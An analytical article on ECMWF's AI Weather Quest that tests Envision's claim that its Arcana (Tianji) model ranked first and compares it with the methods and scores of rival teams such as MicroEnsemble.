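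This is a serious limit for anyone concerned with extremes, because the outer ranges include many weeks that are merely warm, cold, wet or dry. To test their method on rarer events, Guan and colleagues had to train it on 20 ranges of 5% each and separately score its forecasts of weeks above the 95th percentile or below the 5th. The Quest doesn't require those probabilities, and a good RPSS doesn't guarantee that a model would get them right.

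The contest also doesn't test the timing of weather within the week. Three days of hard frost followed by four mild days can have the same average as seven cool days, but the demand for heating would be very different. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026), which describes ECMWF's own sub-seasonal AI model, gives a good reason for using weekly averages: at this range, day-to-day variation is large compared with the part that anyone can predict.

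The contest doesn't score wind or sunshine, the two quantities that matter most for wind and solar output. Pressure is a partial substitute for wind, since pressure differences between places drive wind. But ECMWF scores each grid point separately. A team could give the right odds of high pressure in Ireland and of low pressure in Denmark without knowing how likely the two are to occur together, and that combination largely determines how windy it is in between. The Quest also scores each variable separately, so it doesn't test how well a team predicts the probability of a week that is cold, still and overcast, which a grid operator may fear.

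## How to check the first place on the leaderboard

ECMWF publishes the scores on an interactive leaderboard. To check Envision's claim, a reader has to choose the same settings that Envision used, and Envision hasn't said what they were. ECMWF's guide to the page describes four filters:

| Filter | Options | Setting when the page opens |
|---|---|---|
| Season | SON 2025, DJF 2025 and so on | The latest season with scores |
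| Week | 1 to 13 | The latest week with scores |
| Forecast window | Days 19 to 25, or days 26 to 32 | Days 19 to 25 |
| Variable | Temperature, pressure, precipitation, or the average of all three | The average |

Two buttons then switch between a table for the chosen week alone and a "period-aggregated" table for the season up to that week. Both views have the same eight rankings, and a different team can be first in each.

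A claim of first place therefore needs to include the season, the week, the forecast days and the measure used, as in "first in SON 2026 after week 5, for days 26 to 32, on the average of the three variables". MicroEnsemble comes much closer to this than Envision does. On its web page, MicroEnsemble gives the season, September to November 2025, and names each of the three variables for which it claims first place.

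The week filter also lets readers see earlier tables. If Envision meant SON 2026, the season table for week 5 (the forecast of 10 September) was current on 21 October, and the table for week 6 or 7 was current when the press release came out on 30 October. Someone who opens the page in December without changing the filters will see a later table, in which Arcana may rank higher or lower.

ECMWF ranks each team by its best model. In the guide's example, the top two models both belong to CMAandFDU, a joint team of the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University, so MicroEnsemble is the second-ranked team even though its best model is third. Arcana's margin is therefore the gap between its best model and the best model from any other team, which may not be on the next line of the table.

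Each table has a graph of the teams' ranks week by week and another of the models' scores, so a reader can see whether a lead came from one exceptional week. Clicking a team's name opens its profile, with a record of what it submitted for each week, window and variable. On ECMWF's page for Arcana, the reader has to choose a season and a model to see this record. Until it loads, the page seems to show a default message that the team submitted no entries, which isn't evidence that Arcana didn't compete.

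Readers can also check ECMWF's pages of regional scores, which list the ten teams with the best global season scores for each window. If Arcana led a season table, it should be among those ten, and the spreadsheets on those pages would show where its advantage came from.

As of 22 November, the topic list on ECMWF's contest forum included no announcement of the SON 2026 results. Without figures from the leaderboard, the only evidence that Arcana was first is Envision's own claim, and Arcana's score, its margin and the number of weeks it submitted are unconfirmed. The dates still show a good deal about what kind of first place it could have been.

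### Which season was the latest one?

Counting to day 37 of each forecast, when its scores come out, gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks of SON 2026 with scores |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Last scores for JJA 2026 | 0 |
| 18 September | First scores for SON 2026 | 1 |
| 24 September | Awards webinar for the first year | 1 |
| 21 October | Envision's first publicity | 5 |
| 30 October | Envision's press release | 7 |
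| 11 December | Last scores for SON 2026 | 13 |

The seventh set of scores came out on the day of the press release, so Envision may have written the release with only six.

The "latest season" in 中金在线's article could be JJA 2026, which was complete, or SON 2026, which still had eight of its 13 weeks left to score.

The best evidence that Arcana did not finish first in JJA 2026, the fourth season, is in the programme for the September webinar (WMO, 2026). CMAandFDU's talk summary describes its model FengshunAdjust as "currently leading" that season. The team wrote this while the season was still running, so it doesn't establish who finished first, but Arcana would have had to overtake FengshunAdjust late in the season to win.

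The list of speakers supports the same conclusion. ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) announced talks by CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT (a European team led by a company called the climate data factory), but not by Arcana. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* shows that the winner gave a talk after each of the three earlier seasons, so one would expect the same after the fourth.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. ECMWF posted the list on 1 September, when two of the season's 13 weeks had no scores yet, so a team that took the lead on one of the last two Fridays would have done so too late to affect the list. The webinar also celebrated the whole first year, so ECMWF may have chosen speakers for their results over several seasons.

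Envision's wording fits SON 2026 better than JJA 2026. Envision begins its 21 October article by saying that ECMWF had recently published the table. By then, the final scores for JJA 2026 were 40 days old, while the newest scores for SON 2026 were five days old. The leaderboard page also opens on the latest season with scores, so anyone who visited it that week would have seen SON 2026 first.

However, "latest edition" in Envision's Chinese press release and "wins" in the German one suggest a finished season. A company could easily use such words for standings in an unfinished season, and a six-week wait to announce a completed win is harder to explain. Envision most likely meant SON 2026, in which case "wins" was premature.

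ECMWF announced the SON 2025 and DJF 2025 results on the Monday after the last scores. If it does the same for SON 2026, it will announce the result around 14 December.

### Which forecast window?

The article's "days 26 to 33" is only one day longer than the second forecast window, so Envision was probably looking at the table for days 26 to 32. Readers have to change the filter to see that table because the page opens on days 19 to 25.

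A team can rank differently in the two windows. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) shows that LP, a one-person team from the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, finished that season second in the first window and third in the second window. MicroEnsemble finished first in both.

The model behind a team's rank can differ between forecast windows. In ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025), CMAandFDU reported that its hybrid model did better in the first window and its purely data-driven ensemble did better in the second. The hybrid used ECMWF's dynamical forecast, which may have helped more at the shorter range.

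The second window, days 26 to 32, is also harder. LP's three scores for the season averaged about 0.067 in the first window and 0.035 in the second, and its pressure score fell from 0.047 to 0.001. When even good teams score this close to zero, the gaps between them are likely to be small, and chance can more easily change who comes first.

Arcana more likely led only the second window than both, because leading both would have helped Envision's case and Envision didn't mention it. But the article is too loosely written to be sure.

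### Who were the "nearly 20 teams"?

Earlier season tables were about this size. In DJF 2025, 37 teams took part, but only 18 qualified for the season ranking on all three variables. In SON 2025, 13 of 35 teams qualified. Between 25 and 31 teams submitted forecasts each week that autumn, but some didn't cover every variable and so couldn't appear in that week's average.

Loegel, Talib and colleagues gave 13 and 18 as the numbers of models that qualified in the two seasons, but ECMWF's slides give them as numbers of teams. The slides are almost certainly right, because ECMWF reported on its science blog that 39 models qualified across those seasons, and 13 and 18 add up to only 31.

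Teams can drop out of a season table but can't join it late, so the final table may have fewer teams than October's.

The article's description of these rivals as "top teams" is generous. Only seven of the 18 teams in the DJF 2025 ranking scored better than climatology in either window. The standard has risen since the contest began, according to ECMWF's newsletter, so the proportion may have been higher by autumn 2026. Still, probably well under 20 teams had a realistic chance of first place.

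Which teams are in the season table matters more than how many. MicroEnsemble won the first two seasons and CMAandFDU won the third. If either team missed a week that autumn, it would be absent from the table, and first place would be less impressive. A reader can check the table for both names in a few seconds.

### How far to trust an early lead

An early lead in a previous season did not predict the final top scorers. The first scores for MAM 2026 came out on 20 March. Four days later, ECMWF's *MAM leaderboards are out!* reported "some interesting surprises", with CLINT in first place after one week in the forecasts for days 19 to 25. When the season ended, ECMWF listed CMAandFDU, SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers.

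Five weeks are better than one, but weekly results vary a lot. Fahamu, a team from a climate centre in Kenya that serves East Africa, published its weekly first-window results for SON 2025. Its rank moved between 11th and 16th, including a five-place fall in a single week. Its pressure score ranged from −0.13 to 0.20, although it used the same named model throughout. LP's pressure score for a whole season was 0.047, so one week's luck can be several times as large as the skill the contest is meant to measure.

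Fahamu's results also show that a team's rank can fall while its score improves. It came 11th in week 2 with an average score of −0.44 and 16th in week 12 with −0.38, presumably because other teams did better still.

Even a strong team can have bad weeks. CMAandFDU finished second that season, although it reported that the pressure scores of its model FengshunAdjust had dropped sharply twice. Two such weeks out of 13 are a setback, but if both had fallen in the first five, the early table would have made the model look much worse than it was and whichever team was ahead of it look better.

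#### What chance alone would do

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much an October lead means. Suppose two teams are equally good, the difference between their scores each week is pure chance, and the weeks are independent. The chance that the team ahead after *n* weeks is still ahead after 13 is then

1/2 + arcsin(√(n/13)) / π

with the arcsine in radians. This comes to 71% after five weeks and 76% after seven. The early leader has an advantage because its good weeks stay in the final score. Arcana could therefore quite easily lead in October and again in December without being any better than its closest rival. With several equally good rivals, it would be less likely to stay ahead of all of them.

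The missing score matters because the size of the lead strongly affects how easily a rival could catch up. A lead of 0.002 could disappear the following Friday. If Arcana led by 0.02 after five weeks, a rival would have to beat it by an average of about 0.0125 over the remaining eight to catch up. With the same lead after seven weeks, the rival would need an average of about 0.023 over the remaining six.

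There is still little data for a statistical test. ECMWF compares AI models with its own IFS using the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which considers both the sign and the size of the differences between two sets of scores. One could apply the same test to the weekly scores of Arcana and the runner-up. If the two teams were equally good, there would be a 2 in 32 chance (6.25%) that one of them would win all five weeks. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so even a perfect record over five weeks would not be statistically significant. Seven wins out of seven would be significant, with a probability of 2 in 128 (1.6%).

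#### Fewer tests than it seems

These calculations treat the weeks as independent, but neighbouring weeks often share influences such as El Niño. Five of them may therefore contain no more information than two or three independent weeks.

The two windows cover much of the same weather, so together they provide less evidence than two separate periods would. The first five forecasts of SON 2026 covered the weeks from 31 August to 4 October in the first window and from 7 September to 11 October in the second, so four of the five weeks are the same. If Arcana led in both windows on 21 October, its ten weekly results would cover only six weeks of weather.

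The same goes for the thousands of grid points. Neighbouring points usually have similar weather, and a disturbance in the tropics can affect whole continents. In autumn 2025, ECMWF found that AI models outscored dynamical ones globally, with large improvements in the tropics. For pressure, the AI models did especially well over the Maritime Continent, the region around Indonesia. A team that happens to forecast one such region well for a month can raise its global score a lot.

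Entering several models can also raise a team's score. According to ECMWF, a team with three models can submit up to 18 forecasts a week, and each table uses only the team's best model. If all three were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would on average score 0.85 standard deviations above its true level. If chance typically moved a five-week score by 0.02, for instance, this would add about 0.017. The gain is smaller when the models resemble each other, as Arcana's three seem to. Every team may enter three models, but many enter fewer. In DJF 2025, 37 teams entered 66 models, an average of fewer than two each.

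Teams also improve their models during a season. The number of models that beat climatology rose during SON 2025, while the scores of three unchanged models stayed stable. ECMWF concluded that the gains came from model development rather than from weather that was easier to predict. A model that leads in October may therefore face better rivals in November. It may also have improved, in which case its early scores understate how good it is now.

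#### What counts in Arcana's favour

Envision says Arcana led on all three variables, which would be hard to explain by luck alone. If seven teams were equally good and the results for the three variables were independent, a team that led on one would have a 1 in 49 chance of also leading on the other two. The real chance is higher, because a team usually uses the same model for all three and a favourable month can help with each. Even so, three first places in one season table would be considerably stronger evidence than one.

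If a single model led on all three variables, it must also have the highest average, so its first place on the average adds no information beyond those three first places. If different Arcana models led on different variables, none of them necessarily had the best average, and the overall first place would be a separate result. The leaderboard shows the models' names, so it is easy to check which case applies.

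MicroEnsemble's model MicroDuet kept its lead across two seasons, coming first in both windows in SON 2025 and again in DJF 2025. The seasons had different weather and more teams qualified in the second, so luck is a much less likely explanation for two wins in a row than for five good weeks. Arcana would need a similar run to support the same conclusion.

Outsiders can examine the result in more detail once the season is complete and ECMWF releases the forecast files. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* announced the release of all teams' forecasts for the previous winter for independent verification. With the same files for autumn 2026, anyone could rescore Arcana and its closest rival week by week and check whether Arcana would still have been first without its best week or two.

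## What is known about the model behind the entry

ECMWF asks every team to describe its models in a public questionnaire, and Arcana's answers are the best evidence of what it entered. Its brief answers on ECMWF's team page describe ArcanaSpherical, ArcanaSphericalv2 and ArcanaSphericalBeta as "spherical-based transformers", a type of neural network, trained on daily averages from ERA5. The team reports using a maximum of 16 to 64 graphics processors (GPUs) and one to five people for each model.

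The team leader, Yuchen Zhang of Envision Energy, "provided ideas". Lanxiang Xing, a student at Tsinghua's Envision institute, ran the main experiment. Two other students, Huakun Luo and Yuchen Ma, processed the data and validated the model. The answers list no role for the fifth member, Mingsheng Long of Tsinghua.

The team told ECMWF that it had not validated its models against observations or independent data before submitting, although the same form credits Luo and Ma with validation. Both answers can be true if the two students tested the models on years of ERA5 that they had kept out of training. The team also reports no publication, so outsiders have no test results and too little detail to rebuild the models. By contrast, ECMWF's questionnaire for AIFSgaia, an entry from its own researchers, gives the training objective, the number of training iterations (200,000) and the ensemble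 size (200 forecasts), and cites a paper.

The only stated difference between Arcana's models is the data they start from. ArcanaSpherical and ArcanaSphericalBeta use "HRES 0h", the estimate of the current atmosphere from which ECMWF's high-resolution forecast begins. ArcanaSphericalv2 uses only ERA5, which is first released about five days behind real time. At the Sunday deadline, its newest complete day would be Tuesday, a day older than the data the other two can use. The team gave identical answers for ArcanaSpherical and ArcanaSphericalBeta, so it isn't publicly known how those two differ.

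Starting from HRES also has a drawback, because a network trained only on ERA5 then begins its live forecasts from data that differ slightly from its training data. Schloer and colleagues explain that ECMWF produced ERA5 with an old version of the IFS at about 31 km, while its current analysis comes from a newer version at about 9 km that treats the sea surface differently. They trained the main version of their model on both kinds of data, but Arcana lists only ERA5.

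None of the answers mentions a dynamical model's forecasts as input. If the answers are complete, Arcana is data-driven in the contest's sense, and its skill at three to four weeks doesn't come from ECMWF's dynamical forecast.

### How a spherical transformer works

Arcana has published nothing more about its design, but other teams have described similar models. These models start from global maps, typically of temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at several heights. *VistaCast* (2026), another sub-seasonal AI model, uses a 1.5-degree grid, so each map has 29,040 values. Its developers rescale each variable using its usual mean and spread so that variables in different units have comparable sizes.

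*VistaCast* also uses daily averages, because changes within the day are unpredictable at this range and the remaining skill comes from slow patterns. This matters little in a contest that scores weekly averages. But a model trained on daily averages can't by itself forecast the wind for a given hour, let alone for every ten minutes.

The network turns the values at each point, or in each small patch of points, into a list of numbers. It then updates that list repeatedly with information from elsewhere on the globe, using a calculation called attention. For each point *i* it computes a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, all of them lists of numbers. How much point *i* takes from point *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

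w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

new value at i = Σ_j w_ij v_j

Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and the weights for each point add up to 1. During training the network learns how to compute the queries and keys, so it can pick up links between distant places, such as the effect of rain over the Indian Ocean on weather over Europe.

Comparing every point with every other takes a lot of computation, because a 1.5-degree map has about 840 million pairs of points and a 0.25-degree map has more than a trillion. *CaFA* (2024) reduces the computation by splitting the attention calculation into smaller parts. For example, a model could compare each point with the 240 on its line of latitude and then with the 121 on its line of longitude, which takes 361 comparisons instead of 29,040. According to Guan and colleagues, ECMWF's AIFS-SUBS restricts attention to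 a sliding window along bands that spiral around the globe.

A flat map also distorts the poles. Neighbouring points on a 1.5-degree grid are 167 km apart along the equator but only 4 km apart on the last row before the pole. At the pole itself, all 240 points are the same place. A network that treats the map as a picture handles every patch of six by six points in the same way, even though the patch measures about 1,000 by 1,000 km near the equator and is only about 170 km wide at 80 degrees north. The picture also separates the left and right edges of the map, which are neighbours on the globe.

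A network can learn to allow for these distortions, but it then has to use some of its limited training data to learn geometry. A spherical design builds the geometry in, for example by weighting each point by area, as ECMWF does in its scoring, or by measuring distances along the globe. AIFS-SUBS uses a grid with fewer points on the lines of latitude near the poles. *PEAR* (2025) works with equal areas, and *CirT* (2025) is a "geometry-inspired" transformer for sub-seasonal forecasts. "Spherical-based" could refer to any of these approaches.

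### Reaching day 32 and producing probabilities

AIFS-SUBS takes as input the state of the atmosphere at two times 24 hours apart and forecasts in one-day steps. If Arcana works similarly and starts from Wednesday's average, it needs 32 steps to reach the end of the second forecast window.

Small errors can add up from step to step. A network that makes its forecast 0.02 degrees too warm at each step could be about 0.6 degrees too warm after 32 steps. To limit this, Schloer and colleagues trained their model first on single days and then on chains of three. A team can also avoid the steps by training a network to predict the weekly average directly.

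Arcana may use either method. The team's answer on limitations, "We are trying to extend the forecast lead time", is odd because the model already has to forecast to day 32. The team may have written the answer early in development, or may have been aiming for the 45 days that Envision advertises.

The biggest gap in the answers is how Arcana produces its probabilities. A single run gives only one temperature per place and day.

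AIFS-SUBS gets its probabilities by adding fresh random noise inside the network for each forecast, so that one starting state leads to many different outcomes. During training it makes four forecasts at a time. The training objective is a fair, continuous version of the RPS, which rewards forecasts that spread about as widely as real outcomes do. A network trained only to minimise squared error would tend to produce a smooth average of the possible outcomes. According to *VistaCast*, FuXi-S2S, a sub-seasonal model that forecasts up to 42 days ahead, also adds noise to the network's internal values, in amounts that depend on the weather.

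A simpler method is to have a network estimate the limits or probabilities of the ranges directly, and *QuantWeather* (2026) proposes a "quantile-aware" method for sub-seasonal rain. Another is to take one forecast and add a spread based on past errors. Suppose a place's weekly temperatures have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so the warmest fifth begins about 1.7 degrees above normal. If the forecast is 0.6 degrees above normal and past errors had a standard deviation of 1.9 degrees, the chance of the warmest range is about 28%. A good correction of this kind could affect Arcana's rank as much as the transformer does.

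### How Envision describes Tianji

Envision's publicity describes a much larger system. According to 中金在线's article of 21 October, Tianji uses petabytes of data and a cluster of about a thousand GPUs or similar chips. It can produce a short-range forecast in one minute and a full global forecast in ten. Besides standard global weather data, it uses Envision's satellite monitoring and measurements from wind farms and other energy sites. 中金在线 also lists measurements from industrial parks and factories, and reports that Envision trained the model at its Mission Gobi AI computing centre.

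| Subject | Arcana's answers to ECMWF | Envision's publicity for Tianji | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Yuchen Zhang | Zhang Yuchen (张育宸) | Agree |
| Method | Transformer, with no mention of physics | Physics combined with deep learning | Differ |
| Training data | ERA5 | Global weather data, satellite data and site measurements | Differ |
| Time resolution | Daily averages | 10 minutes | Differ |
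| Grid spacing | Not stated | 5 km | Arcana silent |
| Forecast range | Not stated, but the contest requires 32 days | 45 days | Compatible |
| Computing | 16 to 64 GPUs | About 1,000 accelerators | Compatible |
| Source of probabilities | Not stated | Not stated | Both silent |

The strongest link between Tianji and Arcana is the name Zhang Yuchen. 中金在线 calls him the chief scientist of Tianji, and he is almost certainly the Yuchen Zhang of Envision Energy who leads Arcana. The difference in computing is easy to explain, because one project may use only part of a company's cluster.

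The difference in data is harder to dismiss. ECMWF asked about training data, giving observations and satellite data as examples, and the team answered "ERA5 reanalysis data" for all three models. Storing 46 years of daily averages for 80 variables and levels would take only about 160 gigabytes at 1.5 degrees and about 5.6 terabytes at 0.25 degrees, still far less than a petabyte. The full hourly ERA5 archive is petabytes in size, so Envision may be counting the data it holds rather than the data used for the entry.

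The claimed resolution is also far finer than the entry needs. A global 45-day forecast at 5 km and ten-minute intervals would contain about 130 billion values per variable, compared with 1.3 million for daily averages at 1.5 degrees. Envision advertises this detail for "any region", so it may calculate it only for regions that customers request.

The entry is most likely Tianji's coarse global model for the weeks ahead, to which other components add local detail. *打破算力瓶颈！一块显卡实现全球7公里级气象精细化预报* (冯 and 刘, 2026) describes another Chinese system that works this way. Its developers froze a global model with a 0.7-degree grid and trained extra modules to refine the output to 0.07 degrees, or about 7 km, every two hours. The training took about four weeks on a single GPU. In ten-day test forecasts, the refined output was about as accurate as the coarse model's on representative measures for the lower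 atmosphere. Finer output therefore doesn't necessarily contain more information about the large-scale weather, and 5 km maps for day 45 are not evidence of forecast skill at that range.

The questionnaires could also be out of date if Arcana added data or physics to its models without revising its answers. This would explain the remark about lead time, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

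Arcana may be a separate research model that Envision markets under the Tianji name. A student ran the main experiment, and the team's list of members does not include Zheng Ying, whom 中金在线 names as the head of the Tianji model. To rule this out, Envision would have to show that the product it sells uses Arcana's forecasts.

### What "physics AI" could mean

The label may describe Tianji's purpose rather than how it works. In January, China Daily reported Envision's view that the next leap lies in "physical artificial intelligence", which it described as AI that directly governs physical systems. Under that definition, any weather model that helps run a power grid could be part of physical AI, even if its network contains no physics equations.

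*超越谷歌、微软、英伟达、华为，“远景天机”拿下国内外气象AI多个冠军* (2026), a September article from 新浪网 credited to a committee of the China Energy Conservation Association, describes Tianji as a third generation of forecasting. It says Tianji differs from dynamical models like the IFS and from purely data-driven "black box" models because it "fuses" physical mechanisms and deep learning, but the article doesn't explain how.

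One way to do this is to put equations inside the network. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet*, did so for rain forecasts based on radar. The underlying idea is that rain moves with the air and also grows or fades:

∂R/∂t + v · ∇R = s

Here *R* is the rain intensity, *v* is the rain's velocity and *s* is the rate at which it grows or fades. The network estimates *v* and *s*, the equation gives the rain at later times, and another part of the network adds fine detail. In a purely learned model, a rain band might blur or vanish for no physical reason.

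NowcastNet is the best evidence that Arcana's team knows how to build physics into a network. Three of its authors, Yuchen Zhang, Mingsheng Long and Lanxiang Xing, share names with three of Arcana's five members. They are almost certainly the same people, since Tsinghua University's *Prof. Wang Jianmin and Assoc. Prof. Long Mingsheng’s Published NowcastNet in Nature* (2023) credits the model to the team of Long and Wang Jianmin at its School of Software. But NowcastNet forecasts rain only a few hours ahead. Moving the rain bands on today's radar forward would be useless for a forecast of day 19, because they would be long gone by then. NowcastNet also combined physics and learning three years before Tianji, so Envision's claim to the "first" physics AI weather model is hard to defend without a narrow definition.

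Developers can also penalise a network during training when it breaks a conservation law. The total mass of dry air barely changes, for example, so the training objective could be

loss = forecast error + λ × (mass after the step − mass before it)²

where *λ* sets how heavily a violation counts. This matters more in long forecasts. If the global average pressure drifted by 0.1 hectopascals a day because the model was creating air, it would be off by about 3 after a month. A penalty only discourages such errors, but a model can also rescale its output after every step so that the mass stays exactly right. Neither Arcana's answers nor Envision's publicity mentions conservation laws.

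In a hybrid model, a neural network corrects a dynamical model or replaces its least reliable parts. Arcana's answers are evidence against the entry being a hybrid, since two of its models use only the starting state of ECMWF's forecast and the third uses none of the forecast. Other parts of Tianji could still be hybrids.

In its loosest technical sense, "physics AI" covers any network into which developers build knowledge of the Earth, including the Earth's shape. *Searth Transformer* (2026), a paper on a shorter-range weather model, has the phrase "geospheric physical priors" in its title. A spherical transformer would qualify as physics AI in this sense, which is the only technical one that Arcana's own answers support.

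Building more than geometry into a global model is still a research goal. *Foundation models in Earth system science*, a September 2026 review by Su, Cao and colleagues, lists physical inconsistency among the field's current problems and networks with built-in physics among its future directions. Nobody can tell from the contest whether Tianji has such a network, because the files that ECMWF releases contain probabilities for three variables, which don't show whether a model conserves mass or energy.

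## How the other leading teams work and what they scored

Arcana seems to forecast without help from a physics-based model. MicroEnsemble, the Microsoft-led team that won the Quest's first two seasons, starts from ECMWF's dynamical forecast and corrects its errors. These were the leading teams of the first year:

| Season | First place | Next places |
|---|---|---|
| SON 2025 | MicroEnsemble in both windows | CMAandFDU second in both windows |
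| DJF 2025 | MicroEnsemble in both windows | LP second for days 19 to 25 and third for days 26 to 32; AIFS third and fourth |
| MAM 2026 | CMAandFDU | SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 |
| JJA 2026 | Unconfirmed; CMAandFDU led during the season | Unconfirmed |

According to ECMWF, only five models from the 35 teams in SON 2025 and seven from the 37 teams in DJF 2025 beat climatology in both windows. It named the seven DJF teams as MicroEnsemble, LP, AIFS, CMAandFDU, UWAtmos (from the University of Washington, NVIDIA and the Chinese Academy of Sciences), CLiMA (a US climate-modelling alliance) and the anonymous scienceAI.

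ECMWF also compares the entries with its own IFS and with an average of six dynamical models from ECMWF, the United States, Canada, Russia, South Korea and Japan. Both are harder to beat than climatology. Guan and colleagues report that, over the first two seasons, MicroEnsemble's MicroDuet was the only model that significantly outscored the IFS for every variable in both windows. In DJF 2025 it was also the only one to beat the six-model average on all three variables. At least two other models beat the IFS on the average score by smaller margins. LP's model did so in DJF 2025, and ECMWF's AIFSgaia did so over the two seasons together.

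LP published its scores for DJF 2025 beside those of the IFS, in slides for ECMWF's awards webinar. The last row averages the three variables:

| | LP, days 19–25 | IFS, days 19–25 | LP, days 26–32 | IFS, days 26–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |
| Average | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.017 |

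MicroDuet must have averaged more than 0.067 in the first window and 0.035 in the second, but probably only slightly more, since ECMWF described it as finishing "just above LP".

MicroEnsemble's run ended in spring 2026, partly because of a technical fault. The team says on ECMWF's *MicroEnsemble* page that a problem with its input data led it to submit "sub-optimal forecasts" in MAM 2026. It reported the problem for StillLearning, one of its three models, but MicroDuet uses the same correction method and was probably affected too. CMAandFDU's win that season is therefore weaker evidence that its methods had overtaken MicroEnsemble's. The runner-up, SBUHybrid, consists of two researchers at Stony Brook University in New York, and ECMWF's *SBUHybrid* page lists their model as a hybrid.

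More models beat climatology as the year went on, but much of the growth came from new models. In August 2026, ECMWF looked separately at "established" models, those that had competed in at least 80% of the weeks, and found that the number with positive scores had stayed fairly stable. The growth therefore doesn't show that each model was getting better, which qualifies ECMWF's earlier conclusion that the gains in the first season came from model development. Both findings can hold if teams improved mainly by entering new models rather than by refining old ones.

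The same analysis found especially high scores during the current event in the tropical Pacific, where El Niño and its cold counterpart La Niña occur, and during recent heatwaves outside the tropics. A score from autumn 2026 may therefore be higher than one from autumn 2025 only because the weather was easier to predict. Judging Arcana's progress would require comparing it with the IFS or an unchanged rival over the same weeks.

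### MicroEnsemble: correcting the probabilities

MicroEnsemble entered three models. StillLearning uses a method called probabilistic bias correction (PBC), Huracan uses a neural network called PoET, and MicroDuet combines the two.

PBC grew out of a method in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting* (2022), which raised the skill of ECMWF's temperature forecasts for the contiguous United States by 60 to 90%. The older method corrects the predicted temperature or rainfall, while PBC corrects the predicted probabilities, which the Quest scores.

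It first counts how many of ECMWF's ensemble forecasts fall below each of the four limits between the ranges, then makes two separate corrections to the resulting cumulative probabilities.

The simpler one, Debias++, removes the average error at each grid point. It learns that error from about 20 years of ECMWF's forecasts for past dates. For each limit *k*, the correction is

corrected probability = Fₖ + average of (Oₖ − Fₖ) over the past cases

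where Fₖ is the forecast probability of a week below the limit, and Oₖ is 1 if the week did come in below it and 0 if not. Say the model gives a 30% chance that next month's week will fall in the two coldest ranges. At this time of year, it has given an average of 28% for that outcome, which has actually occurred 38% of the time. The model runs too warm, so Debias++ adds 10 percentage points and forecasts 40%.

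The method uses past cases from dates within 14, 28 or 35 days of the target date, depending on which span would have given the lowest error over the previous three years. A narrow span suits places where the model's error changes quickly with the season, while a wide one provides more cases.

The other correction, Persistence++, also uses recent weather. At each grid point it fits a linear regression:

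corrected probability = a + b·Cₖ + c·Oₖ(last week) + d·Oₖ(earlier week) + e·Fₖ

Cₖ is how often weeks at this time of year fell below the limit over the preceding 20 years. "Last week" is the last complete week before the forecast starts, and the earlier week is roughly three weeks before that. The regression estimates the weight of each from past forecasts.

Suppose it has learned weights of 0.6 for climatology, 0.05 for last week and 0.35 for the dynamical forecast, with the other terms at zero. Climatology gives a 40% chance of the two coldest ranges, and the dynamical forecast gives 55%. The corrected probability is 48% if last week was that cold and 43% if it wasn't. The weight of 0.35 also reduces overconfidence, like the factor of 0.4 in the earlier temperature example.

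PBC corrects each limit separately, so the results can contradict each other. They might give a 30% chance of the coldest range but only 28% for the two coldest together, which is impossible. PBC replaces such values with the closest ones that never decrease, here 29% for both. This never worsens the RPS, because the score measures squared distance from an outcome whose cumulative values also never decrease. Finally, PBC averages the two corrected forecasts.

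Persistence++ contributes more than the other correction. In tests on 2016 to 2024, it scored significantly higher than ECMWF's own corrected forecast in five of the six combinations of variable and window. The exception was pressure in the second window. Guan and colleagues retrained the method for each test date using only data available by then. This is a fairer test than fitting it once to the whole record, although they designed the method with knowledge of those years.

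### PoET and the combined model

PoET uses a network with about 27 million parameters to adjust the weekly averages from each of ECMWF's 100 ensemble forecasts before they are turned into probabilities. The network's inputs include all the available weather variables and fixed features such as terrain, soil and vegetation.

PoET uses the same kind of attention calculation as Arcana's transformer, but between forecasts rather than between places. When adjusting one forecast, the network can use the other 99, so it can treat an outlier differently from a forecast similar to most of the others. Because attention works with any number of forecasts, the team could train PoET on ECMWF's runs for past dates, which have only ten members each, and apply it to the full ensemble of 100. The team then counts the adjusted forecasts in each range.

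In tests on 2024, PoET raised the first-window temperature score from −0.08 to 0.19 and the pressure score from −0.09 to 0.10, according to slides that MicroEnsemble presented at ECMWF's first awards webinar. The precipitation score rose only from 0.03 to 0.04. The baseline was ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble, so much of the gain comes from removing drift, which simpler methods also do. The tests also covered only one year, and 2024 was the warmest on record, which favours forecasts that lean warm.

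PBC can also correct PoET's output. In 2024 this added 5 to 7% to the temperature scores, 15 to 23% to the pressure scores and 68 to 98% to the precipitation scores. MicroDuet uses whatever worked best that year for each variable: PBC applied to ECMWF's forecast for precipitation, PBC applied to PoET's for pressure, and an equal mix of the two for temperature. The team considered only these three options for each variable and window, which reduced the risk of picking one that did well by chance. The choice also worked well in live forecasting, where MicroDuet came first for every variable in both windows in SON 2025.

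### Does MicroDuet double ECMWF's skill?

On its web page, MicroEnsemble claims that MicroDuet "doubles the predictive skill" of ECMWF's corrected dynamical forecast. The claim is roughly true for the average of the three variables, but the long test of PBC doesn't support it for temperature or pressure.

In tests on 2016 to 2024, PBC improved on ECMWF's corrected temperature scores by 26 to 37% and on its corrected pressure scores by 16 to 32%. For precipitation, ECMWF's corrected forecast scored close to zero and PBC scored about 0.07. If we take the middle of each range and average over variables and windows, PBC's score is about 0.095, which is 1.7 times the corrected forecast's 0.057. MicroDuet also includes PoET, so it may do somewhat better.

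The live scores are consistent with this. MicroDuet needed about 0.087 in the first window and 0.034 in the second to double the IFS's averages for DJF 2025. It scored at least 1.5 times the IFS's average in the first window. In the second, it beat LP's 0.035, so it at least roughly doubled the IFS's average.

LP's much simpler method also scored twice as high as the IFS in the second window. The IFS's score was so small that doubling it, from 0.017 to 0.035, required lowering the average forecast error by less than 2%.

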